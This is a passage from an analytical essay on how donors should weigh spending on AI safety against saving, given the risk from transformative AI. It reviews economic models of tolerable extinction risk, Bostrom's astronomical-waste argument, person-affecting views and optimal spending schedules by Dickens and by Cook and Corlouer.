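Growiec and Prettner ask a similar question and reach much stricter limits on acceptable risk. They compare growth of 1.75% a year without an AI takeover to faster growth after one. With a 3% discount rate and 30% growth after a takeover, their planner would accept up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction with logarithmic utility, 0.28% when γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% when γ is 2. The last figure is thousands of times lower than Jones's cutoff for the same γ, even though their planner is offered faster growth.

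Most of the gap comes from the zero point, the level of consumption at which life has a utility of zero. Jones sets it from the value of a statistical life. Growiec and Prettner set it at a consumption of 1, which they interpret as a subsistence minimum. Their results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000, so for someone who consumes $47,000 worth of goods a year, subsistence would be $1 a year.

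With logarithmic utility, this assumption does little harm, because it makes a year of life worth about 11 years' consumption, not far from Jones's six. With more curvature, the value becomes extreme, reaching about 430 years' consumption when γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 when γ is 2. Changing only this value in their formula to Jones's six changes the tolerable risks as follows.

| γ | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | With a year of life worth six years' consumption |
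|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Curvature still makes a large difference in the last column, but moving from the logarithm to a γ of 2 divides the tolerable risk by about seven instead of about 40,000. Their preferred figure of 0.28% therefore mainly reflects an assumption about how bad life must be before it is no better than death, and is weak evidence that ordinary risk aversion makes even tiny extinction risks unacceptable.

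They also model delayed catastrophe, which Jones's model leaves out. With a γ of 1.5 and the same growth and discounting, the planner would accept TAI that was certain to end humanity, as long as the end came at least 196 years after the takeover. With logarithmic utility, 42 years would be enough. Both figures depend on the same zero point and on discounting at 3% a year, which makes a year of wellbeing two centuries from now count for about 0.25% as much as a year today.

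### Extensions and objections

Jones's first model stops all growth when the AI is switched off. Tom Houlden corrected this in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that allows growth of 2% a year without AI. With near-logarithmic utility, 10% growth under AI and a 1% annual risk, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. If growth under AI is much faster than 10%, the correction matters less.

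Houlden also considered a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI brings growth of 30%. The pause raises welfare only when curvature is low and either the discount rate is low or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain is 3.27% of the value of the future. In the other cases, the delay reduces welfare by more than the added safety increases it.

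Planners with low curvature are the least worried about extinction, but the pause helps them because they run the AI for much longer, so a lower annual risk protects them for many more years. This result applies to planners who choose how long to use AI. A society that will use it indefinitely, whatever its γ, would gain from the lower risk every year. Houlden's separate results on the best length of pause are less reliable. In August 2025 he reported a coding error in them, and his corrected results show that a pause is best in cases where the original results showed no pause.

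The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, applies curvature to the number of people as well as to what they consume. If AI brings a singularity and raises population growth from 1% to 2%, a planner who adds up utilities accepts a 52% risk of extinction. A planner who values the logarithm of population accepts 36%, and one with still greater curvature accepts 8%. The 8% is close to Jones's 7.1% for a singularity without longer lives, as we would expect if extra people count for almost nothing. The 36% is less trustworthy because harsimony sets the starting population to 1, arguing that this cannot affect the decision. This repeats the mistake of setting starting wealth to 1, since the people already alive then count for nothing and only growth in their number has value.

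Another objection is that Jones's model gives everyone the same gains, while real growth might enrich only some people and expose everyone to the danger. Suppose half the population gets 10% growth and the other half stays at 2%. When γ is 2, the average total falls from 341.7 to 333.3, and the cutoff falls from 4.9% to 2.5%. Unequal gains therefore strengthen the case for caution, at least if the people left behind would not have done better without AI.

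Extinction may also be worse than the deaths of everyone alive. Jones notes that his model counts a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10% of the population. Growiec and Prettner explain that people might reasonably treat the two differently because births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. A planner can allow for this by adding a fixed value to every surviving world, which corresponds to A in the foundation's objective. If the fixed value equals all the welfare in the world without AI, the cutoff for 10% growth at a γ of 2 again falls to 2.5%. People who think humanity could one day fill much of the reachable universe would add a far larger value.

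An opposite concern is that a fixed ceiling undervalues the future. Houlden cites an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that new products raise the ceiling. Someone with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, so unlimited money buys a better life now than it did then. If TAI raised the ceiling by only 10%, the cutoff for a singularity at a γ of 2 would rise from 7.1% to 15.6%. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more generally that describing a future by its consumption and survival leaves out much of what makes life good. For example, freedom and worthwhile activity could become more or less common as people grow richer, and γ doesn't account for either change.

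The calculations go beyond the simple point that people who value extra wealth less will risk less to get it. When γ is 2, halving mortality justifies several times as much risk as making consumption infinite, and a mistaken zero point can matter more than a mistaken γ. But many of the inputs are unknown, so the exact figures may suggest false precision, and Jones does not offer his cutoffs as a guide to policy.

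### Pools and single donors

Curvature applies to the whole pool of money that will serve the same purposes after TAI, whoever owns it, so utility is almost linear in a small donor's own savings, as in the earlier example of adding a million dollars to a billion. The pool's γ still determines how much each of the donor's dollars will be worth.

Suppose the 100 million dollars in the earlier example belong to a thousand people with 100,000 dollars each. The group is spending 20 million on safety, and savings will grow tenfold. One member is deciding whether to give her money to safety or save it. If survival is valued as in the table of best budgets, a dollar given to safety does about 7.4 times as much good as a dollar saved when γ is 2, 1.1 times as much under logarithmic utility, and a quarter as much under linear utility. Her 100,000 dollars is too small to change these ratios, so she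 should give all of it to safety in the first two cases and save all of it in the third.

A small donor therefore has no reason to split her own budget in the group's ideal proportions. If the group spends too little on safety, she can help most by giving everything to safety, and if it spends too much, she can help most by saving everything. If it spends the right amount, either choice does about equally well.

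Her own investment returns raise the value of each dollar she saves, while the group's returns lower it. If her savings grow by a factor r while the pool grows by G, the boom multiplies the value of each dollar she saves by r × G^(−γ). When γ is 2 and only her savings grow tenfold, each dollar she saves becomes ten times as valuable. When everyone's savings grow tenfold, each dollar she saves becomes a tenth as valuable. A donor who holds the same AI shares as other donors should expect something close to the second case. When γ is above 1, high returns favour saving only if her investments do well when the rest of the pool does not.

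Deciding which money belongs to the pool takes some judgement. If a donor wants to fund work that governments will also pay for after TAI, government budgets count too, and her savings are worth less. If hardly anyone else would fund the cause, the pool is small and her own savings can run into steeply diminishing returns. Money she keeps to live on can also run into steeply diminishing returns, depending on how quickly extra money loses value to her.

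## Testing whether the chance of a good outcome outweighs leftover resources

A donor has to choose a curvature only if leftover resources matter enough to affect the decision. Kiely thought they did not, which amounts to assuming that A, the fixed value of a good outcome, is enormous. The classic argument for such a large A comes from a short philosophy paper about how fast humanity should develop new technology.

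### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, starts by estimating how many people space could support. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about ten trillion stars. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10^23 people at a time, and every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion lives. His larger estimate allows for minds that run on computers. A star could power about 10^42 operations a second and a human brain performs about 10^17, which raises the loss to roughly 10^29 lives a second. His argument requires only that the number be very large, so neither estimate has to be accurate.

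Inferring lost value from lost lives requires two premises. One is that welfare adds up, so a happy life counts for no less because many other happy people exist. The other is that a life in the distant future counts as much as a life today. Bostrom thinks both can be relaxed a little. For example, part of a world's value might come from its diversity, which may grow more slowly than its population, but the conclusion would still follow if some other large part of its value kept adding up. He also assumes that these lives would be worth living, which seems to him a modest assumption about people able to settle a supercluster.

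Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk should be a utilitarian's "priority number one, two, three and four", even though the argument so far seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to change the date of settlement by more than years or decades. If we can affect whether settlement happens at all, even slightly, that effect matters far more.

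Maxipok came later and addresses anyone pursuing the impartial good, not only utilitarians. It is also a more modest claim, since Bostrom called it a rule of thumb "at best". A reader of *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes that phrase and distinguishes the rule of thumb from what they call "strong maxipok", the claim that nearly all impartial consequentialists should adopt maxipok as a guiding principle. Kiely wanted the objective in Dickens's model to give leftover resources no value at all. That needs something closer to the strong version, because a rule of thumb can have exceptions.

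### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom writes that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but we can reconstruct it. If a civilisation produces value at a steady rate for a billion years, it loses 1% of the total by starting ten million years late. A one-point gain in the probability of getting that total is worth about the same. The figure is "more than" ten million years because galaxies last for several billion years, not just one.

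The starting odds change the figure slightly. If the chance of a good outcome is 80%, raising it to 81% makes up for a delay of 12.3 million years out of a billion.

By the same calculation, if leftover money only let us reach the stars a year sooner, it would be worth as much as reducing existential risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point. Kiely considered only this use of leftovers, and he was right to call it trivial.

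The result depends heavily on not discounting the future. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-year delay loses about 1% of the future's value, so reducing risk by one percentage point justifies about one year of delay instead of ten million. At 0.001% a year, it justifies about a thousand years. So Bostrom's remark that his conclusion can accommodate some discounting holds only for rates far below those economists normally use, or for rates that fall towards zero over time.

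Speed is an unusually weak alternative to safety, though, because a delay removes only a small part of a very long future, and the longer the future, the smaller that proportion is. Other uses of money might improve the whole of that future, in which case its size doesn't affect the comparison. The condition for the best safety budget compared the proportional gain in p with the proportional loss in the value of a good outcome. At p = 0.8, reducing risk by one percentage point is worth as much as improving the average good outcome by 1.25%, whether the future contains ten billion lives or 10^40. To conclude that leftovers don't matter, Kiely must therefore also assume that leftover money can't improve a good future by any noticeable proportion.

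### Good outcomes of unequal value

Bostrom himself wrote, in a passage that *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall into two sharply separate groups, the very good and the very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. The paper calls the two-group picture Dichotomy and argues that maxipok depends on it.

To test this, the paper divides the effect of any action x into two parts:

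(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the average value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript b marks what happens if the decision-maker wastes the money. The first part, which is the only one Maxipok counts, is the value of making survival more likely. The second is the value of making the surviving futures better.

In the paper's example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1% chance of extinction this century, and a strong world government would remove that risk. The same government would permanently reduce diversity and freedom, making the future 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without the world government is worth 1, removing the risk gains 0.01 and the reduction in diversity and freedom loses 0.05, but Maxipok still recommends the world government.

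Dichotomy would rule such cases out, and the paper considers three defences of it. One is that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become the best kind of society. But according to the paper, an immortal dictator might learn what is valuable and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it.

The same hope has an economic version. People's selfish wants run out as they get richer, so someone with a vast fortune might end up spending most of it on doing good, even if their desire to do good is weak. But other desires may be just as hard to satisfy as the desire to do good, such as wanting to build endless temples or collect star systems.

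Another defence is that the best uses of resources may be so much better than all others that any future without them is worth almost nothing by comparison. The paper takes no position on this, but says that even with such a gap, futures would not fall into two groups if different people controlled different parts of space. For example, if people devoted to the best uses held 30% of all resources, the future would have about 30% of its possible value.

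The third defence is that value has a ceiling, which a wide range of good futures might reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) examine this idea in *No Easy Eutopia*, part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live free and very happy lives in and around an unspoiled natural Earth, with no war and little suffering. Most people would say that this world achieves much of what a future could. But if value is linear, so that twice the resources used equally well are worth twice as much, it achieves almost none of it. About 20 billion galaxies are within humanity's eventual reach, so even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would have only one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

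A ceiling on value does not by itself make the utopia nearly as good as the best future. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain countless alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, so value is almost linear in practice. If the ceiling applies only to the difference humanity makes, the result depends largely on how the view counts bad things. A view that caps goods and bads separately can rate a vast civilisation poorly even if it devotes only a tiny proportion of its resources to causing suffering, because that is still a lot of suffering, and once goods reach their ceiling, more happiness cannot make up for it. Of the views they examine, only a low ceiling on humanity's own contribution, applied to goods and bads together, makes a near-best future easy to reach, and they find that view implausible for other reasons.

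This is a problem for Kiely's position. The argument for an enormous A relies on adding up welfare across galaxies without limit, which makes some good futures billions of times more valuable than others. A low ceiling on value would make good futures roughly equal, but the largest would then be worth little more than a pleasant solar system. A donor who accepts such a ceiling can still value survival far above leftover resources, but she can't use Bostrom's numbers to justify doing so.

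Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a simple model of why good futures might vary. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Because the factors are multiplied, one very low factor makes the value low even if the other four are high. Each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile scores 0.034 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 0.48. By the same calculation, half of all futures score below 0.01.

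The numbers depend entirely on how many factors there are. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have only 10^-20 of the value of a near-best one, which would make improving good futures astronomically more important than surviving. About 66 factors like those in the model would be enough to give that figure. It also objects that a product of numbers between 0 and 1 can never be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than none. In a *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse agreed that the series does not discuss negative futures. He said that he and MacAskill had left them out to keep the argument focused, and did not consider them very unlikely or unimportant.

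A narrow target can still be likely to be hit if people aim for it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Convergence and Compromise*, note that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers build them on purpose. They find it more plausible that a minority who care about doing good will get much of what they want by bargaining than that everyone will come to agree. They also warn that threats and extortion could cancel or reverse the gains from such bargains.

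For a donor, the weak point in this argument is the step from the claim that good futures vary in value to the claim that money can improve them. If the chance of survival is 80%, perfect safety would raise it by a factor of 1.25, while a future that averages 3% of the best possible value could improve by a factor of more than 30. But these figures don't show how much improvement a million dollars would buy. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, the most lasting decisions will probably concern the handover of control to AI, the legal rights of digital beings, and the ownership of space. Some of these may already be settled when TAI arrives, so money to influence them may have to be spent earlier, when it would compete with both safety spending and saving. The variation among good futures is therefore a better argument against maxipok than for saving money.

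### Wealth that becomes a share of space

Saved money would matter more if it gave its owner a lasting share of everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) explains how that could happen. In the past, as owners accumulated more capital, each unit tended to earn less and wages tended to rise. A third hammer, for example, is not much use to a worker with two hands. Advanced AI and robotics could end this pattern, because machines that need no workers stay useful however many there are. Almost all income would then go to the owners of capital.

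If everyone also faced the same tax rate, saved the same proportion of their income, earned the same return and suffered no shocks, each person's share of the world's wealth would stay fixed after the transition ended. If some people save more or earn higher returns, their shares grow indefinitely. Patel, introducing the essay, describes a future in which the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors control all the galaxies.

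*Beyond Existential Risk* also raises the possibility that groups will divide space roughly in proportion to their power at the time of settlement. If wealth determines their shares, dividing 20 billion galaxies by world wealth of very roughly 500 trillion dollars gives one galaxy for every 25,000 dollars. At that rate, leftover resources clearly matter if value is linear in resources, but if value has a low ceiling, one well-run galaxy may already be as much as anyone needs.

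A donor couldn't keep her share just by holding on to her money, however. Suppose investments return 30% a year and a foundation spends 5% of its assets annually, the legal minimum in the United States, while everyone else reinvests everything. The foundation's share of world wealth would fall by more than half in 20 years. A donor's share also depends on what she owns. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to fall in value relative to the companies that build and supply AI, especially private ones that small investors can't buy into. They argue that over a long enough period, nearly everything will belong to people who invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, by maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. Portfolios chosen this way outgrow the rest, but that is no reason to value the resulting money logarithmically.

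The argument depends on a forecast of full automation. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most studies find firms can't easily replace workers with capital today, and Trammell and Patel accept this. Governments might also redistribute wealth. Trammell and Patel think a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to contain inequality, but that it would be difficult to enforce because owners could move new investment abroad or into space. If a settlement divided the galaxies equally among eight billion people, each person would get two and a half galaxies, regardless of how much they had saved.

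Two readers of the essay doubted that today's property would keep its meaning. One argued that money is a crude way to compress many kinds of value into a single number, and that a truly intelligent technology would replace it with something better instead of producing more of it. The other expected AI systems to end up owning nearly all capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets and AIs would understand them sooner than people. This reader also thought that states would have less reason to protect people's interests once they no longer depended on people as workers, soldiers and officials.

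A donor should not count this last danger twice. If losing control of the world's capital means that humanity permanently loses most of its potential, it is an existential catastrophe, and the formula already multiplies leftover resources by the probability of avoiding one. The donor should reduce the value of savings further only for losses of property in futures that otherwise go well, through taxation or a change in what money is for.

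### A break-even calculation

Suppose a donor with a billion dollars accepts the linear view and expects wealth shares to last. She scores the future at 1 if people with her aims use all of space, and she believes a given amount of resources is worth a tenth as much when other people use it as when she does. The chance of a good outcome is 80%, and spending a billion dollars on safety lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points.

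If she saves the money, she gets two millionths of space. Other people would have used those resources to produce a tenth as much value, so the gain is nine tenths of two millionths, or 1.8 millionths. She gets this only if the outcome is good, which reduces the expected gain to 1.44 millionths. If she spends the money on safety, she adds 0.0001 to the probability of a future worth 0.1, an expected gain of 10 millionths. Spending on safety is about seven times better. Saving becomes better if a billion dollars raises the probability of a good outcome by less than about 0.0014 percentage points.

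The number of galaxies doesn't affect the result, because it would multiply both sides of the calculation equally. The size of the donation makes no difference either, as long as a million dollars buys a thousandth as much safety as a billion. The result depends heavily on what the donor thinks of other people's aims.

| Value of others' use of resources, compared with the donor's | Safety compared with saving | Risk reduction per billion dollars at which the two are equal (percentage points) |
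|---|---|---|
| One half | 63 times as good | 0.00016 |
| One tenth | 6.9 times as good | 0.0014 |
| One fiftieth | 1.3 times as good | 0.0078 |
| One hundredth | 0.6 times as good | 0.016 |
| One thousandth | 0.06 times as good | 0.16 |

Saving is the better choice if other people's use of resources is worth less than about a sixty-fourth of the donor's. This condition is hard to meet because "other people" include everyone who shares her aims. If like-minded people hold just 2% of the world's wealth, other people's use is worth at least a fiftieth of hers on average, even if everyone else's use is worth nothing. A donor who still prefers to save must believe that she and a very small group are almost the only people who would use the galaxies well. If she thinks other people's use is harmful, making survival more likely would do harm by her standards, but a future with little or negative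 value overall would hardly count as a good outcome.

The five-factor model gives a less extreme case. If the donor's own use of resources were perfect and everyone else's averaged 0.03, spending on safety would still be about twice as good as saving. Few donors have grounds to assume their own use would be perfect.

Nearly all the inputs are guesses. World wealth is the firmest because statisticians estimate it, but 500 trillion dollars is a round number and the total will change before anyone settles space. The 80% is a guess, but it matters little, because replacing it with 50% or 100% only changes the advantage of safety to 11 times or 5.6 times. The one tenth is a moral judgement. The figure of 0.01 percentage points matters most and has the least evidence behind it, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety work lowers the risk. If the true figure is ten times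 smaller, saving the money is better.

The calculation also assumes that the donor's share of wealth today will be her share of space. If there is only a one-in-five chance that wealth will count when people divide up space, safety becomes about 35 times as good as saving. If wealth is certain to count and her investments make her share ten times larger, saving becomes 1.4 times as good as safety. With both changes, safety is about 3.5 times as good as saving. Only growth relative to everyone else matters, so a boom that lifts all investments equally would not help her. Bargaining could also raise the value of her share if she wants distant galaxies and most other people prefer things closer to home.

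The chance of a good outcome still outweighs leftover resources in this example, but only by a factor of seven, which one mistaken guess could reverse. In the comparison with delay, the factor was in the millions.

### Counting only people who already exist

Both sides of that calculation give full weight to people who will be born in other galaxies millions of years from now. Person-affecting views, as Bostrom defines them, hold that our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On these views, extinction is bad because it cuts short existing lives, and the loss doesn't include people who never come to exist.

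*Astronomical Waste* already considers this case. Bostrom reasons that if nobody alive today will live to benefit from space, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive when he wrote. He puts this loss in the same range as those from poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be very important but would not dominate everything else, and a donor's best cause would depend on what she could do most effectively.

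As a rough estimate, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves an average of 800,000 of the eight billion people alive today. At the price assumed above, that takes a billion dollars, or 1,250 dollars per life. Suppose leftover money could save a life for 5,000 dollars after a good outcome, and that a good outcome has an 80% chance. A billion dollars left over would then save 160,000 lives on average, a fifth as many. The two uses save equally many lives if a billion dollars lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points, which is close to the break-even point in the galaxies example. A donor can therefore reject the astronomical argument and still put safety first, provided safety work is as effective as the example assumes. If TAI cures most diseases, it may also be hard to save lives for 5,000 dollars each.

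Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence supposes that existing people might live much longer. It assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once would then increase life expectancy if the chance of surviving the launch, multiplied by 1,400 years, is more than 40 years, which means the risk of universal death must be below about 97%.

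The highest acceptable risk depends mainly on how much life people stand to gain. It would be 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, and 67% if life also became twice as good. Diminishing returns to life-years matter less. Bostrom uses a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of the research on health, and this lowers the highest acceptable risk in the simple comparison from 97% to about 93%. Curvatures estimated from people's use of money are much higher.

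The 97% figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. When AI safety can improve over time, waiting is usually better in the model. For most combinations of starting risk and rate of progress, the best delay is less than ten years. It is longest when safety improves fairly slowly, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast and achieves too little if progress is very slow. People who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay.

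This greatly shortens the delay that a reduction in risk can justify. In Bostrom's model, one person in 40 dies each year until the launch. If the chance of a good outcome is 80%, waiting another year is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. Lowering the risk by one point therefore justifies about half a year of delay, compared with more than ten million years on the impartial view. Half a year is probably too short, since the paper also gives a figure of about 170,000 deaths a day, or roughly 0.75% of the population a year instead of 2.5%. At the lower rate, one point justifies nearly two years of delay.

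In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct or that it is his own overall view. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible mixed view, and that working out what each part implies is worthwhile.

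The paper's results apply to safety gained by waiting, while people continue to die. Research that makes AI safer without delaying it avoids this loss of life, and longer lives make it more valuable, as they did in Jones's model. If each of eight billion people stands to lose 40 years of life, reducing the risk by one percentage point saves 3.2 billion years in expectation. If each stands to lose 1,400 years, it saves 112 billion. A donor with person-affecting views might therefore oppose a long pause but still give generously to safety research.

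Leftovers can become important again if existing people live long enough to use the resources of space themselves. *Astronomical Waste* observes that Bill Gates does not seem dramatically happier than many people of far more modest means, which suggests that extra resources soon stop improving a life. But Bostrom adds that future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not level off. Someone who expects this has a strong selfish reason to save. If she gives one million of her two million dollars to safety, she gives up half of her claim on the future. At the price assumed above, her gift lowers everyone's risk, including her own, by one in ten million. Nearly all the benefit goes to others, so a population of such people would spend far less on safety than they would all want spent.

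## Setting a donor's spending schedule

The calculations so far have treated safety spending as a single sum. But a donor decides every year how much of a fund to give away, without knowing how many years remain before TAI arrives. Money held back earns a return and may buy more research later, but it may still be unspent by then. Three published models treat the arrival of AGI or the "singularity" as the deadline and calculate a spending schedule from a forecast of its date. Depending on the model and the forecast, the best plan can be to spend nothing for decades or to spend a third of the fund in a year.

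### Dickens's 2021 model

Dickens's 2021 model takes six inputs: the donors' starting capital, the return on their investments, the median date of AGI, the median cost of the research needed to make it safe, and a measure of uncertainty about each median. The date and the cost both follow log-normal distributions, in which a value twice the median is as likely as a value half the median.

The donors choose what share of their remaining capital to spend on research in each of the next 20 decades. An optimisation program searches for the 20 shares that maximise the objective set out earlier, the expected logarithm of leftovers summed over the decades. Dickens used decades because yearly decisions would have given the program too many variables to handle.

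If AGI is very unlikely in the current decade, the donors spend nothing and let their investments grow. Within a few decades of the median date for AGI, they spend about 30% of their capital per decade, or 3% a year. If that date passes without AGI, they slow down, probably because a long wait under a log-normal distribution suggests a longer wait ahead. The 3% peak is for a median date of 2050, which was 29 years away when Dickens wrote. With a median ten years away, the donors spend 5% a year in the first decade and 1 to 2% a year afterwards. With a median a century away, they spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1% a year.

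A two-decade example shows how much such results can depend on the logarithm. Suppose the foundation with 100 million dollars spends some of it at the start of each decade, and the rest grows by 5% a year, or 63% over the decade. AGI arrives at the end of the first or second decade. As before, the foundation counts money in millions, and the chance of a good outcome is 80% with no safety spending and rises towards 90% as total spending grows.

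| What the foundation values | Spent in the first decade if AGI has a 20% chance of arriving by its end | Spent in the first decade if that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of leftovers, A = 0 | 0% | 10% |
| Logarithm of leftovers, A = 100 | 48% | 62% |
| Survival only | 86% | 100% |

In every row, the foundation spends at least as much when AGI is likely to come early as when it is unlikely to, but the amounts differ greatly between rows. With a 20% chance of early AGI, the foundation in the first row waits, then spends 18% of a larger fund in the second decade. The foundation in the last row spends 86 million at once and the rest ten years later.

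Dickens found the same contrast between his published model and the earlier draft that valued only survival. This is the cleanest published comparison of the two objectives because the objective is the only change he reports. He gives no figures for the draft, so we know the direction of the effect but not its size.

Both versions assume that donors can turn any amount of money into research immediately. If safety organisations need years to hire and train people, donors who wait until the decade of greatest danger will get less research for their money than the model implies, so they should start spending earlier.

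### Cook and Corlouer's model

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer wrote the Center on Long-Term Risk model, which deals with several of these delays. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence. Influence is the degree of control the funder has over how others develop AGI, through personal contacts, for example, or through policy. The funder's money, M, its stock of research, R, and its stock of influence, I, change over time as follows, with the authors' best guesses filled in:

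M′ = r × M − x_R − x_I

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03 × R

I′ = c × x_I^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25 × I

Here a prime marks the change per year, r is the growth rate of unspent money, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. Because research spending has an exponent of 0.3, doubling it in a given year produces only 23% more new research. Research loses 3% of its value a year as AI methods change. Influence halves in less than three years if the funder stops paying for it. It also becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, so c falls from 1 in 2015 to 0.6 in 2022 and eventually to 0.02.

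The two stocks combine into a single measure of preparedness, S, and preparedness determines the chance of success, Q, if AGI arrives at that moment:

S = [k × R^0.3 + (1 − k) × I^0.3]^(1/0.3)

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)))

The weight k sets the importance of research relative to influence. (The authors call it γ, which here means curvature.) Q follows an S-shaped curve, and l and S₀ set how steep it is and where its middle lies. The funder then maximises

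U = ∫ f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t. The 2% discount rate allows for other disasters that would make the work useless.

The post prints Q without the reciprocal, as 1 + e^(−l × (S − S₀)). That expression is always greater than 1, so it can't be a probability, and it falls as preparedness rises. A simplified version elsewhere in the post has the correct form, so this looks like a slip in the write-up. Anyone who codes the model from the text should also check the sign on the decay of influence, because the printed equation and value together would make influence grow on its own.

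Cook and Corlouer solve the problem with optimal control theory. Each stock has a shadow price, which is the amount one more unit would add to U. Along the best schedule, an extra dollar is worth the same whether the funder saves it or spends it on research or influence. The equations have no exact solution, so Cook and Corlouer use a program to search for a numerical one, and they warn that it doesn't always find the best schedule.

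The main results are based on an assumed starting fund of $4 billion that grows at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. The table gives approximate average annual spending from 2022 to 2030 as a percentage of the fund.

| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

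The figures are given as ranges because they vary slightly between passages of the post. In the easy case, the funder would already have a 25% chance of success if AGI arrived immediately. That chance is 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

A harder problem calls for more spending when AGI is near and less when it is far away, because the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. When preparedness is low, a little more of it barely changes that chance. A funder with decades to spare can save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve, but one that expects AGI in eight years has to try to reach it now.

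How much a donor gains from the best spending schedule depends on the problem's difficulty and the median date. The authors compared their best schedules with spending a constant 4% of the fund each year. The best schedule gives 39% more utility when the difficulty is medium and the median date is 2030, but less than 2% more when the problem is hard and the median date is 2050.

The model has around 40 adjustable inputs. Cook chose their values and says he thought about each for at least five minutes, and sometimes no longer. When he later tested schedules against wide ranges for nearly all the inputs, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. In a second model in the post, which covers skills and trust as well as money, the funder uses 5 to 10% of its capacity a year on immediate work if the median date is 2030, but at most about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050.

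### Adding leftovers to the model

Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that a funder might attach some value to money left after AGI, which their objective leaves out. To include it, we can put the value of a good outcome inside the integral:

U = ∫ f(t) × Q(t) × [A + u(M(t))] × e^(−0.02t) dt

This changes the reason for holding money. In the original model, a saved dollar is useful only because it earns interest and can pay for safety work later. With the new objective, the shadow price of money, v, follows

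−v′ = r × v + f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t) × u′(M)

The post's version of this condition lacks the minus sign. The first term on the right is ordinary interest. The second is an extra return equal to the discounted marginal utility of leftovers times the chance that AGI arrives now and goes well. For example, if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving this year and a 60% chance of going well if it does, each saved dollar has a 6% chance of becoming a useful leftover this year. The original solution also requires the fund to be empty at the end of the period. That requirement must be dropped because a logarithmic funder would never choose to hold nothing.

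The post's figures give a rough idea of how much difference this would make. If the funder starts with 10% more money and spends it well, U, the discounted chance of success, rises from 0.317 to 0.332. With money counted in millions and A at zero, a good outcome with 4 billion dollars left scores 8.3, so this rise is worth about 0.12. If the funder keeps the extra money instead, and the fund is about its starting size when AGI arrives, the logarithm of leftovers rises by 0.095 in the worlds that go well, which is worth about 0.03 on average. Spending the extra money on safety is then about four times as good as keeping it.

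With an A of zero, the two uses are about equally good once spending has shrunk the fund to a quarter of its starting size, so the funder would want to stop running it down at around that point. With an A of 100, safety is more than 50 times as good at the starting size and about 15 times as good at a quarter of it, so the original schedule would need little change.

### Trammell's criticisms

In a review of the model, Philip Trammell, who noticed the problem with units described earlier, thought this kind of model was largely on the right track for someone who can allocate the entire AI safety budget. A donor who controls only part of the budget also has to consider how other donors will respond. This makes the problem a game, which soon becomes too hard to solve if the modeller adds realistic details. Trammell's own work treats the timing of donations as a simple game, and he said this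 was partly why it reaches different conclusions. He wasn't sure which simplification was the better guide for AI safety.

Trammell also thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable. He encouraged others to start from it but to check every detail very carefully.

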